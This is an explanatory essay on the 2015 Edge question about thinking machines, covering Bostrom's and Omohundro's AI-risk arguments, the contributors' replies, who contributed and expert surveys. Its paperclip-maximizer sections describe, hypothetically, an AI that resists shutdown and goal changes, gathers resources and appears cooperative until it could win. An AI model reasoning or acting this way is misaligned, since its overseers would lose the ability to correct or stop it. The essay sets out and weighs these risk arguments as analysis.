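# The 2015 Edge question on thinking machines and what its contributors made of AI risk

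## What was the 2015 Edge question, and which argument about AI lay behind it?

Edge is a website on which John Brockman, a literary agent, published essays and conversations by scientists, philosophers, artists and technologists. Each January he asked a large group of them a question, posted their short answers, and later published the answers as a book. In 2006 he asked "What is your dangerous idea?" and in 2009 "What will change everything?" For 2015 he asked "What do you think about machines that think?"

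The question drew 186 responses totaling about 131,500 words, or roughly 700 words each. The Marginalian's *What to Think About Machines That Think*, a review of the later book, quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's three-sentence answer in full. Dyson did not believe that thinking machines existed or would exist in the foreseeable future. If he was wrong, he wrote, his thoughts on the question were irrelevant, and if he was right, the question was irrelevant. The book, also titled *What to Think About Machines That Think*, came out in October 2015. It runs to 541 pages, according to *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. The article excerpts the 32 argumentative essays by computer scientists and software engineers.

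Brockman's prompt for the question opens Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He writes that the philosophical debates of the 1980s over whether a computer can "really" think, refer or be conscious have led to new conversations about how to deal with the AIs that many people believe already exist. If these AIs reach "Superintelligence" (he names the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom), they could pose "existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival, and lead to "Our Final Hour" (he names the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote a book of that title). He also notes that the physicist Stephen Hawking had recently warned that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

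He then asks what the machines themselves might be thinking about, whether they expect civil rights or have feelings, and what sort of government they would choose for us. He also asks contributors to grow up, writing "Enough already with the science fiction and the movies." He thinks Alan Turing and the other pioneers of computing have earned a rest too, since everyone knows the history, and he wants rigor this time.

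A contributor who had not read Bostrom would learn from the invitation that superintelligence might be dangerous, but not why, because it leaves out the argument that made the question topical in January 2015. The follow-up questions, about what the machines want and whether they have feelings, treat an AI as a sort of foreign person, a habit Bostrom warns against at the start of his paper on machine motives. The argument for the danger has several parts, which different people worked out over about fifty years.

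### The case as it stood in 2014

The oldest part of the argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that much of the later literature discusses.

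As early as 2003, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom argued that superintelligence would be the most important invention ever made, because it would do the rest of the world's research. The book behind Brockman's prompt is his *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014. Miles Brundage's review in the journal *Futures*, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), gives the book's definition of superintelligence as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. The book first covers the routes by which such a system might arise (AI, faster emulations of human brains, genetic enhancement, and networks of people and machines). It then argues that the default outcome is likely to be a catastrophe, and the last part discusses how to prevent one.

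Bostrom puts Good's explosion into a rough formula. The speed at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it, which he calls optimization power, divided by the difficulty of the next improvement, which he calls recalcitrance:

rate of growth = optimization power / recalcitrance

As long as people do the improving, effort depends on how many engineers there are and how much money they have. Past what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system can improve itself directly, and effort rises with its intelligence. If effort is proportional to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. If difficulty falls, growth is faster than that. If difficulty rises faster than effort, growth slows even though the machine is doing its own research. The outcome depends on how hard the later improvements are, which nobody knew.

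Brundage, who admired the book, thought it hardly settled this question, and he lists people who doubted the explosion. The economist Robin Hanson held that "intelligence" is just our name for being good at many mental tasks using many separate modules, so there is no single place to improve it. Katja Grace, who studied the book in detail, found surprisingly little evidence that spending on a technology strongly affects how fast it progresses. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that exponentially growing complexity might limit machines, and that perhaps the same limit keeps whales and elephants from being geniuses.

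Bostrom's summary of expert opinion gave human-level machines a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, with wide uncertainty in both directions, and he did not claim that they were close. Brundage complained that many newspaper rebuttals missed this and pointed to the weaknesses of existing AI. The argument was that making human-level machines safe is hard enough to justify starting decades early.

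### Two theses about goals

An intelligence explosion would imply only that machines may become very clever. The argument that such machines would be dangerous rests on two claims about intelligence and goals, both of which require a distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final one.

Bostrom named and stated the two claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and repeated them in the book. The **orthogonality thesis** holds that, in principle, an agent of nearly any degree of intelligence could have nearly any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph with intelligence along one and final goals along the other, on which almost every point is a possible agent. By intelligence he means only "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general".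 He leaves aside any richer notion of reason that would also let a fully rational being see what is worth wanting.

That narrow definition lets Bostrom leave open whether some goals are irrational or immoral. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way except when they will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this attitude irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, and says only that such a man could still be excellent at planning. He argues similarly about morality. Even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully grasped them would act on them, a machine could lack whatever faculty grasps them and still be superb at achieving its aims. He allows small exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.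 He adds an important limit in a footnote, that the thesis concerns which combinations are logically possible and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. He calls the difficulty of doing so the value-loading problem.

The other claim is the **instrumental convergence thesis**. Some intermediate goals make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving technology, and acquiring resources.

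He credits the underlying idea to Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had published it four years earlier. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk on the paper, is a robot built only to play chess. It can't play chess if someone unplugs it, so it would rate any action that lets this happen very low. For the same reason, it would favor copying itself onto other machines and acquiring more of whatever helps it play. He thought that forbidding the robot to alter itself would not help much, since a capable system would treat the ban as a problem to solve and might, for instance, build a second program to do what it may not do itself.

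Omohundro also argued that powerful systems would tend to behave as if they were maximizing a consistent score. If you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, you will drive in circles, burning fuel without ever ending up better off by your own standards. A theorem in economics shows more generally that an agent is open to losses of this kind unless it acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some consistent score. Omohundro argued that a system able to rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such inconsistencies. Bostrom is more cautious, because an agent that never meets anyone trying to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort. He also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. We don't say that people have a drive to file tax returns, since they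 do it to stay out of trouble.

Omohundro expected his audiences to agree and move on to designing safe systems. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalled people standing up at his lectures, red in the face, to shout that economics does not describe intelligence. Others told him he was anthropomorphizing, or that his point held only for creatures that had evolved. Several Edge contributors made similar objections.

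### The paperclip machine

The standard illustration is a machine told only to make paperclips. The Alignment Forum's *Paperclip Maximizer*, an entry on a discussion site for AI-safety researchers, traces it to about 2003 and to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, later MIRI's best-known writer. Yudkowsky has since said that he had a different lesson in mind, in which people train a machine toward one goal and it ends up with another that looks arbitrary to us. The simpler version, in which the machine pursues exactly the goal people gave it, is enough to follow the argument of 2014.

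Suppose engineers put a program in charge of a factory and give it the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The program predicts how many paperclips would result from each plan it can generate, then carries out the plan with the highest number. Saying that the program "wants" something need only mean that it chooses plans in this way.

If the program becomes more intelligent in Bostrom's sense, it makes better predictions and searches more widely for plans. At some point it can also predict people, and can work out quite accurately that the engineers would hate a world full of paperclips. It can use this fact in its plans, as it uses facts about steel, but the fact doesn't correct its goal, because the score counts paperclips and not the engineers' approval. The program would rate even a plan to replace its goal with a kinder one by the number of paperclips that would follow.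 A successor that cared about people would make fewer, so the program would reject the plan, and a more intelligent program would predict the shortfall more accurately.

The same reasoning applies to the off switch. Suppose the factory makes a million paperclips a year and could run for ten more years. If the engineers shut it down today, there will be ten million fewer paperclips. A program that compares the two outcomes by their number of paperclips has a reason to stay on, even without any fear of death or attachment to itself. It would let itself be destroyed if a better paperclip program replaced it.

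Resources come last. More wire, electricity and computers all mean more paperclips, and the program's goal sets no upper limit. Even a fixed number might not stop it from using resources. Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is exactly 32 paperclips, and notes that after making them it could use spare resources to keep checking the count, as long as this did not interfere with its goal. People matter to the program's goal for two reasons. The program could use their land, energy and bodies, and they might switch it off.

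### What the argument needs

The argument needs both theses. If orthogonality held but convergence did not, machines might have very strange goals and still leave everybody alone. Brundage gives the example of an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose only aim is to count the blades of grass in a yard. That aim sounds harmless, but the steps the agent might take to protect the count might not be. If convergence held but orthogonality did not, because any sufficiently intelligent mind came to care about human welfare, a machine might still gather resources and guard its off switch, but we would have little reason to object.

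Both theses together are still not enough, since the machine must also be able to act on its reasons. In the factory example, if the engineers would leave a cooperative program running with a probability of nine in ten, and an open attempt to stop them from ever shutting it down would succeed one time in a hundred, then cooperation is worth nine million expected paperclips and resistance a hundred thousand. The program therefore cooperates and looks tame. If its chance of winning rose above nine in ten, it would resist, even though its goal had not changed. Bostrom warned that such an agent's behavior "would instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected more from destroying humanity than from working with it. On this view, good behavior in a weak machine tells us little about how a strong one would behave.

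Yudkowsky later set the case out as numbered premises and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of them he denied. The first two were orthogonality and instrumental convergence, and the third was that AIs might gain capability very fast, end up with a very large lead, or both. Caplan replied in March 2016. He agreed with the first premise that AIs are not automatically nice, accepted convergence, and rejected the premise about capability. He also objected that nobody is automatically nice, humans included, so the first premise ought to say that AIs have a real chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found that plausible, but mainly because governments would build such machines on purpose.

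Caplan's second complaint identifies a real gap, as Bostrom concedes in a footnote. A thesis about which minds are possible does not establish which minds people will build. Bostrom fills the gap with the claim that a simple goal, such as counting sand grains, is easier to build into a machine than human values are. In the 2012 paper he asserts this more than he argues for it. The book offers more support, mainly through examples of instructions that sound sensible but turn out badly when a machine follows them literally. Brundage quotes one from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI ordered to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". Such examples show that a goal can go wrong, but how often goals would go wrong in practice is an engineering question, and in 2014 the evidence on it was mostly thought experiments.

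### The lines of reply

The answers Brockman collected varied widely. Omohundro, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell defended the argument. Others thought the fear comes from imagining machines as people. The AI researcher Roger Schank, for example, wrote that household robots would not form unions because computers have no human needs. Several technologists found a runaway superintelligence technically implausible, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who compared expecting one to seeing a better car engine and expecting warp drive. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, granted that an intelligence explosion was possible but thought engineers could prevent one by limiting the resources a self-improving system can pass to the systems it creates. The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued that destructive behavior is unintelligent because it closes off future options,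 which amounts to denying orthogonality. The philosopher Daniel Dennett saw the real danger in "basically clueless machines" that people give authority far beyond their competence. Kai Krause, a software designer, called the takeover scenario laughable and worried instead about the insurers, drug companies and armies already using AI. The computer scientist David Gelernter argued that happiness lies outside computation altogether, but this claim about minds does not settle what a machine without a mind might do. Tim O'Reilly, the technology publisher, suggested that people might live inside a global AI much as microbes live inside us. Some contributors wrote about something else entirely. The Oxford computer scientist Ursula Martin described a walk across a salt marsh and wondered what kind of machine could find a place in it.

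## Were the answers a reaction to Hawking, Musk and the January 2015 open letter?

When the Spanish newspaper El Mundo ran a selection of the essays on 18 January 2015, it opened with Hawking's warning from the previous month. Four days later Sheizaf Rafaeli, one of the contributors, wrote in his newspaper column that Brockman had asked 180 intellectuals about the question Hawking had been discussing. Edge reprinted both pieces. It is natural to read the collection as a reaction to Hawking, and perhaps also to Elon Musk's warnings and to an open letter about AI research that came out in the same month as the essays.

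The dates only partly support the idea that the answers were a reaction to Hawking, Musk and the letter. The letter came too late for most contributors to have responded to it, and some of the best-known dismissals of AI risk were in print before Hawking gave the interview that Brockman quotes.

### The order of events

Hawking had entered the argument well before December, publishing an article, "Transcending complacency on superintelligent machines", in the spring of 2014 with Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. On 21 June CNBC ran a piece headed "Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and fearing the machine". Bostrom's book came out in Britain in July and in the United States in early September; Muehlhauser (2015), in *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, gives the American date as 3 September. Musk recommended the book on Twitter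 in August, adding that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in October he told an audience at MIT that people building AI were "summoning the demon".

The skeptics also spoke out before January. In October 2014 the philosopher John Searle published a hostile review of Bostrom's book in *The New York Review of Books*, and Michael Jordan, a leading researcher in machine learning, complained of hype about AI and big data. Brooks posted a rebuttal on his company's website on Monday 10 November, and Robohub copied it the next day (*Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, 2014). In it he says he is answering a run of newspaper articles and "high profile people who are in tech but not AI", and he advises them to relax. Motherboard's report on the post set him directly against Musk and Hawking. Edge published its conversation with Jaron Lanier on 14 November, and comments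 on it arrived over the following days. By 30 November the blog Utopia or Dystopia was writing about a group of prominent skeptics that included Lanier, Searle and Jordan.

Hawking's interview with the BBC's Rory Cellan-Jones came only on 2 December. Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, quotes what he said alongside the famous sentence about the end of the human race. Once people had developed AI, Hawking thought, it would "redesign itself at an ever increasing rate", and people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. This is a two-sentence version of Good's intelligence explosion. It leaves out goals, so anyone who met the argument through the interview learned why machines might surpass people but not why that should make them dangerous.

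From 2 to 5 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with large technological risks, held a meeting of AI researchers and safety advocates in Puerto Rico. Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, told attendees that there was a significant chance of human-level AI within their lifetimes, and that such machines "will not be under our control". The institute released its open letter on about 11 January. The Edge essays were online by 16 January, when the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* began printing a German selection.

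The letter was also much milder than the headlines about Hawking and Musk. It called for more research into making AI systems robust and beneficial, with an accompanying document listing research priorities, and did not predict a catastrophe. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* lists Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, among the letter's signatories. The same three wrote an Edge essay regretting how often "doomsday images" appeared in the media. They evidently saw no conflict between the letter and their essay, so a contributor who scoffed at the headlines was not necessarily responding to the letter.

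Contributors who wrote in the last few days could perhaps have read the letter first, but the clearest evidence is against this. Bostrom (2015) writes in *A Difficult Topic* that when his comment appears, the first large meeting to draw up a technical agenda for AI safety "will just have taken place", so he wrote it before the meeting ended and about a week before the letter was public. Yudkowsky's essay mentions the institute's research priorities, but he worked in the small field that the document described and may well have seen a draft. Three of the institute's founders (Tegmark, the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre) also wrote Edge essays, as did Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, Hawking's co-authors from the spring. These people had helped to write the warnings, so they were not reacting to them.

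Everyone else had six weeks at most to respond, because Brockman's prompt quotes the BBC interview, so he must have finished it after 2 December. In that time they could have read Bostrom's book, though Bostrom complains that many senior intellectuals still did not know the recent work on superintelligence. They would certainly have seen Hawking's sentence, which was in the prompt. Brockman also recommended the Lanier conversation there, and it is more useful than Hawking's sentence for explaining many of the dismissals.

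### "The Myth of AI"

Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, had been chief scientist of a face-recognition company that Google bought. According to Brockman's introduction, Lanier stopped by one weekend, thinking about the news reports on Musk and Hawking, and talked nonstop for an hour.

Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, argues that the term "AI" covers two different things. One is a set of techniques, such as recognizing faces or translating text, which he admires and wants people to improve. The other is a story in which these techniques lead to a new kind of creature that will outdo us. He argues that people who welcome this creature believe the same story as those who want to stop it, who now include Hawking and Musk. He thinks AI would probably threaten us less if it were real than it does as a fake.

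Lanier spends most of the talk on the damage the story does. It leads companies to promise too much, and when they fail to deliver, funding disappears and careers end. It also makes people defer to software. A recommendation engine learns from its users' choices, but they have been choosing from what it recommended, so eventually nobody can tell whether it is measuring their taste or shaping it. His main example is translation. Programs translate by matching new text against examples from human translators, and because slang and news change daily, companies have to gather new examples every day from millions of people. If we credit the result to an artificial mind, we forget those people, and the companies need not pay them. He compares this to a priesthood that makes others build pyramids for a god and keeps the benefits.

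Late in the talk, Lanier answers the takeover scenario with a thought experiment in which someone works out how to print cheap drones that hunt and kill people. In one version teenagers or terrorists print them by the thousand, and in the other an AI does. He asks whether the difference matters. He thinks the harm comes from the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, and that worrying about the algorithm lets us avoid the hard political problem of keeping such devices out of circulation.

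Lanier is right that we would need to control the drones in either case. But his example starts when the drones are already flying, and the cause matters more before then, when an AI with the drives Omohundro described would be trying to get hold of them. A planner much better than any terrorist might get past controls that would stop a terrorist. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, similarly objected that Lanier's view was like saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators, not their intelligence.

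Eighteen people commented. The physicist Lee Smolin was puzzled that people worried about AI seemed to offer only a prediction from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, could not see what an AI would gain by making itself unalterable. The psychologist Steven Pinker thought that fears of AI project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In his view, intelligence is only a means of reaching goals and doesn't supply any. The writer Pamela McCorduck sided with Bostrom and expected that many professions would need to work slowly through the ethics of smart machines.

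In his November post, Brooks called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". *Human-level AI always 25 years away* (Wei, 2014) reproduces part of the post. Brooks thought that with spectacular luck we would have an AI with the intentions of a lizard in thirty years. He thought people were confusing real progress on narrow tasks, such as telling whether a picture contains a cat, with progress toward a being with a will of its own. He argued that more computing power would not close that gap, and gave the example of winged aircraft. They had existed for over a century, but engineers had only recently managed to land one on a branch, and did it by working out the mathematics of stalling.

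### The replies

Russell's answer, "Of Myths and Moonshine", appeared on Edge before the end of November. Its opening, reproduced on the forum LessWrong, responds to Brooks's estimate of centuries with an example from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, dismissed hopes of getting power from it as moonshine. The next day the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction. The example shows that a confident expert can be wrong by a very wide margin, but it is one well-chosen case, and other experts who said "not for a long time" have been correct. Russell himself says it does not prove AI will be the end of the world.

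The rest of his reply restates the two theses of the previous section without their names, and adds a mathematical point. A system that chooses values for *n* variables, but whose objective depends on only *k* of them, will often push the others to extremes. For example, a program might divide a budget of 100 between making goods and cleaning up the waste, but score a plan only by the goods, so that *n* is 2 and *k* is 1. Each unit spent on cleaning reduces the goods produced, so the best plan spends 100 on goods and nothing on cleaning. Russell's word "often" is needed, because if cleaning were free the program would have no reason to avoid it. But most things that people care about compete with something else for money, land or time.

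Muehlhauser had replied on 18 November in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014). He suspected that some commenters had not yet had time to read Bostrom, and allowed that they might be answering arguments they had heard from others. Smolin's remark about Moore's law looks like a case of this. It fits the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecast from exponential trends, but not Bostrom, who expected human-level AI later than the most cited AI scientists did. In a 2013 survey, those scientists' median answers were a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Muehlhauser welcomed Pinker's separation of intelligence from goals as a statement of the orthogonality thesis. But Pinker had missed convergence, which applies even to a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. Kelly had missed it too, since protecting one's goals from change is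 one of the convergent means. Kelly had also claimed that no AI had yet made a decision its makers regretted. In response, Muehlhauser mentioned the trading programs that had nearly bankrupted Knight Capital faster than anyone could react.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, replied to Brooks's post and Searle's review rather than to Lanier. His reply, MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), is dated 8 January, about a week before the essays. In it he complains that commenters were quicker to echo or dismiss Musk than to look into the book Musk had cited. Brooks had cited a study of 95 predictions about AI, and Bensinger repeats a point made by one of its co-authors, Kaj Sotala. Brooks concludes from the study that nobody knows when human-level AI will come, but in his next paragraph he tells everyone to relax because it is so far away. Sotala points out that if nobody knows,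 we should not be confident in either direction. Bensinger adds that a long wait might not help much anyway. If ordinary human-level AI is 200 years off and a safe version would take 250, a head start on the safe version matters more than when ordinary AI arrives.

Bensinger and Muehlhauser both worked for an organization that existed to study this danger, so they were not neutral about who had misunderstood whom. But they were right about what Bostrom had written. It is less clear whether the misreadings mattered in Brooks's case. His doubt that anyone could build such a machine soon does not depend on whether it would be malevolent, and is still a reason to give the problem low priority, though not to ignore it.

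The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, later judged that the arguments in the Lanier conversation were broadly representative of the case against worry. Muehlhauser's list from August 2015 gives this some support. It has nine of his replies to critics, including several prominent AI researchers, and he labels six of the replies as about timelines, the subject he had also addressed first in his answer to the Edge commenters.

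### What the essays mention

Sixteen of the eighteen commenters wrote again for the January collection, and some repeated their earlier arguments. Pinker's essay repeats the phrase "parochial alpha-male psychology" in almost the same sentence. Russell again used the story of Rutherford and Szilard to answer those who saw no conceivable risk for centuries. Brooks again complained that people mistake one kind of progress for another. An interview given in December can't have prompted any of these arguments. Pinker and Brooks were still reacting to Musk and Hawking, but to what they had said in the summer and autumn.

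Sixteen contributors make up less than a tenth of the collection. Some of the others plainly had the warnings in mind. Dennett names Musk, Hawking and the philosopher David Chalmers, and the physicist Haim Harari writes of scared "scientific gurus". Neil Gershenfeld, who heads a laboratory at MIT and had commented in November, expects the "exaggerated claims and warnings" to fade as growth in AI levels off. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, discusses Good and Bostrom rather than the celebrities, and doubts that thinking a thousand times faster would have helped him solve the problems of the Middle East.

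Others mention no warning at all. Freeman Dyson's three-sentence answer certainly contains none. Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist, summarized her own essay as a plea not to define thinking by the way adult humans or present computers do it. Samuel Arbesman, a complexity scientist, wrote that we might one day feel *naches*, the Yiddish word for pride and joy, toward our machines. MIRI's excerpts from the computer scientists Ross Anderson, Brian Christian, Marti Hearst, Seth Lloyd and Ursula Martin contain no reply to Hawking, Musk or anyone else who had raised an alarm. They cover what social networks reveal about us, the etiquette of asking a stranger for directions, sensors everywhere, handwritten postal codes and salt marshes. The full essays may contain such a reply, but MIRI chose passages for what they offered on AI's motives and likely outcomes, so it would probably have kept one.

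## Whose opinions does the collection record?

The collection mostly records the opinions of people who did not work with computers. An Edge page lists 191 contributors, with a short description of each. The count by field is as follows.

| Field | People | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science | 39 | 20% | Steven Pinker, Alison Gopnik |
| Physics, astronomy and other physical sciences | 31 | 16% | Freeman Dyson, Lee Smolin |
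| Journalism and nonfiction writing | 27 | 14% | John Markoff, Nicholas Carr |
| Social sciences and humanities, except philosophy | 26 | 14% | Richard Thaler, George Dyson |
| Computing | 24 | 13% | Stuart Russell, Rodney Brooks |
| Business and finance | 13 | 7% | Tim O'Reilly, Esther Dyson |
| Biology and medicine | 11 | 6% | George Church, Eric Topol |
| Arts and fiction | 11 | 6% | Brian Eno, Bruce Sterling |
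| Philosophy | 9 | 5% | Daniel Dennett, Nick Bostrom |

Each person counts once, under the first post or occupation in the description that names a field. Some descriptions name no field. Bruce Schneier, for instance, is listed as a Harvard Kennedy School fellow and an author, and he counts under computing because he is best known for his work on computer security. Edge has updated the page since 2015 (Thaler's entry mentions his 2017 Nobel prize), so a few descriptions may list jobs that people took later.

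Some of the placements are debatable. Daniel Hillis designed supercomputers, but his description begins with the word "physicist", so he counts as one. Joscha Bach works on AI but calls himself a cognitive scientist. MIRI used a broader definition of computer professionals when it chose its 32 essays, but even by that definition they wrote only about one essay in six.

How much this matters depends on the claim. If a contributor says that nobody could build a superintelligence this century, we would want to know whether he has built an AI system. But the orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, and a computer scientist has no obvious advantage over a philosopher in judging it. The largest group in the collection studies the minds of people and animals. That may be one reason so many of the essays compare machines with us, though the word "think" in Brockman's question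 invited the comparison anyway.

The page does not record contributors' sex or background, and guessing from names would be unreliable. For Edge as a whole, BuzzFeed News found in 2019 that about 80% of the more than 900 contributors then on the website were men.

### Why the totals differ

Accounts of the collection disagree about its size. Gizmodo's *Edge Asks The Intellects* first says that Brockman collected 182 responses, but ends with a link to "all 186 responses". The most likely explanation is that a few essays arrived late and the writer updated only one of the numbers. Edge gives 186 in a heading, but the list of names below it has 187 entries. Four of these are joint essays, three by pairs and one by the three founders of DeepMind. That makes 183 + 6 + 3 = 192 people, the number that Maria Popova, a contributor, gave in her review of the book. The page of descriptions has one fewer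 person because it leaves out Tom Griffiths, a psychologist.

Edge does not explain the gap between 186 and 187. The last name on the list is Katinka Matson, the artist who co-founded Edge, and her picture of a dahlia heads the page. If the picture was her whole contribution, Edge may have left it out of the total, but this is a guess. According to Edge's collection of press notices, a German article about the translated book gives the number as 175, so the German edition may be shorter.

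These differences mean that a phrase such as "a tenth of the contributors" could refer to essays or to people, but they don't affect any argument about the collection.

### How Brockman gathered the answers

Brockman chose whom to ask, and he was the literary agent of some of the contributors. Gopnik disclosed in a newspaper column about the question that Brockman was her agent. Scientific American names him as Pinker's agent, and Matson was his wife and business partner. An agent for science writers knows many people who have something to say and can say it well in public, but he has less reason to know researchers who publish only technical papers or whose views are ordinary.

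We don't know how many people declined to answer, or why, so we can't tell whether those who found the subject silly stayed away. The astrophysicist Mario Livio, who received the question, wrote that Brockman sends it to about 200 thinkers every year. That figure would mean that more than nine in ten answered, a remarkably high rate. But Livio was a recipient giving a round number, and Brockman had a far longer list of past contributors to draw on.

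The contributors also wrote without seeing each other's answers (Omohundro, 2015, *Edge Essay*), which makes agreement among them more informative. When several say that fear of AI comes from imagining machines as people, they did not get the idea from one another's essays, though they may have got it from a common source, such as the Lanier conversation, where Pinker had already made the point. Writing separately also meant that they did not have to answer each other's arguments. Bostrom's essay and the dismissals of Bostrom were published together, so readers often have to work out how a skeptic would respond to his reasoning.

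Rafaeli says that Brockman ordered the essays to be short, and that his own essay was shorter than his newspaper column. A contributor can make one point properly in 700 words. Someone who thought superintelligence was possible, distant and dangerous would probably have to leave out two of those points.

The biggest limitation is that Edge did not ask whether or when superintelligence will arrive, or how likely it is to do harm, so most contributors had no reason to give a number. Two people could both write that they were not worried, one because she put the chance of harm at one in a million, the other because she put it at one in twenty but thought engineers would deal with the danger in time. Without figures, these opinions may look the same, though they have very different implications for what anyone should do now.

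Brockman's circle also included donors to Edge. In 2019 BuzzFeed News reported that the largest by far was the financier Jeffrey Epstein. Epstein had served a jail term after a 2008 conviction for sex crimes, and he died in federal custody in 2019 after his arrest on sex-trafficking charges. BuzzFeed's reporters examined Edge's tax filings from 2001 to 2017 and found that foundations associated with him gave $638,000 of the almost $857,000 Edge received in donations, or about three quarters.

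Over the same years Edge earned about $1.48 million from its books, enough to cover the $1.27 million or so it spent on the website and other basic costs, but not also the $706,000 it spent on travel, conferences and meetings. Epstein attended some of these events, including some after his conviction, and met leading scientists and technology executives through them. His last recorded gift, of $30,000, came in 2015. He did not write for the collection, and the finding is not evidence about any of the essays, but it does show that a rich man could enter this circle by paying for its gatherings.

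### What the surveys of experts found

Experts did give dates and probabilities in two surveys from about the same time. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) approached four groups in 2012 and 2013: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (machines with broad, human-like ability), members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of 549 people, 170 (31%) replied. The rate was 65% at the Oxford conferences and 10% among the Greek researchers.

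Respondents were asked when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. The average year for a 50% chance was later, 2081, because a few people named very distant dates and nobody could name a date in the past. Only seven respondents said the chance would never reach 50%.

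Respondents also divided 100 points among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "existential catastrophe". On average they gave 31 points to the two bad outcomes, which does not mean that 31% of experts predicted disaster. The figure depends heavily on who answered. The two conference groups gave the bad outcomes about 35 points, while the Greek researchers gave them 19 and the most cited authors 21. People from the Oxford conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted, supplied 72 of the 170 replies, so the average leans toward people who already took the subject seriously.

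The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s and a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, declined to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom worried that others like him had also stayed away, so they picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them by email. Three answered, and the dates they gave were on average no later than those of their groups. Müller and Bostrom admit that three people are too few to settle the matter.

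*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) avoided some of these problems. In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences of 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, whereas Müller and Bostrom had told people that their answers would go into Bostrom's book. Grace and colleagues also compared the respondents with a sample of non-respondents. The groups came from similar regions, but the respondents had fewer citations on average (about 2,700 against 4,500) and about two and a half fewer years in the field.

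Their definition was stricter, since the machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 45 years. Another group of respondents was asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast was 122 years. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two questions should have had nearly the same answer. The wording alone moved the forecast by 77 years, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single date. On the question about tasks, respondents who had gone to college in Asia forecast 30 years, and those who had gone to college in North America forecast 74.

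The 2016 survey also included an excerpt from Russell's reply to Lanier, with a reference to the Edge page, and asked whether it pointed to an important problem. About 30% of respondents said no, 31% called the problem moderately important, and 39% rated it more important than that. Yet 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. Half thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%.

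These answers don't closely match either the alarmed essays or the dismissive ones. Most of the researchers accepted that Russell had found a real problem but did not want to drop other work for it. An essayist with that view could easily sound like a skeptic by writing only about the second point.

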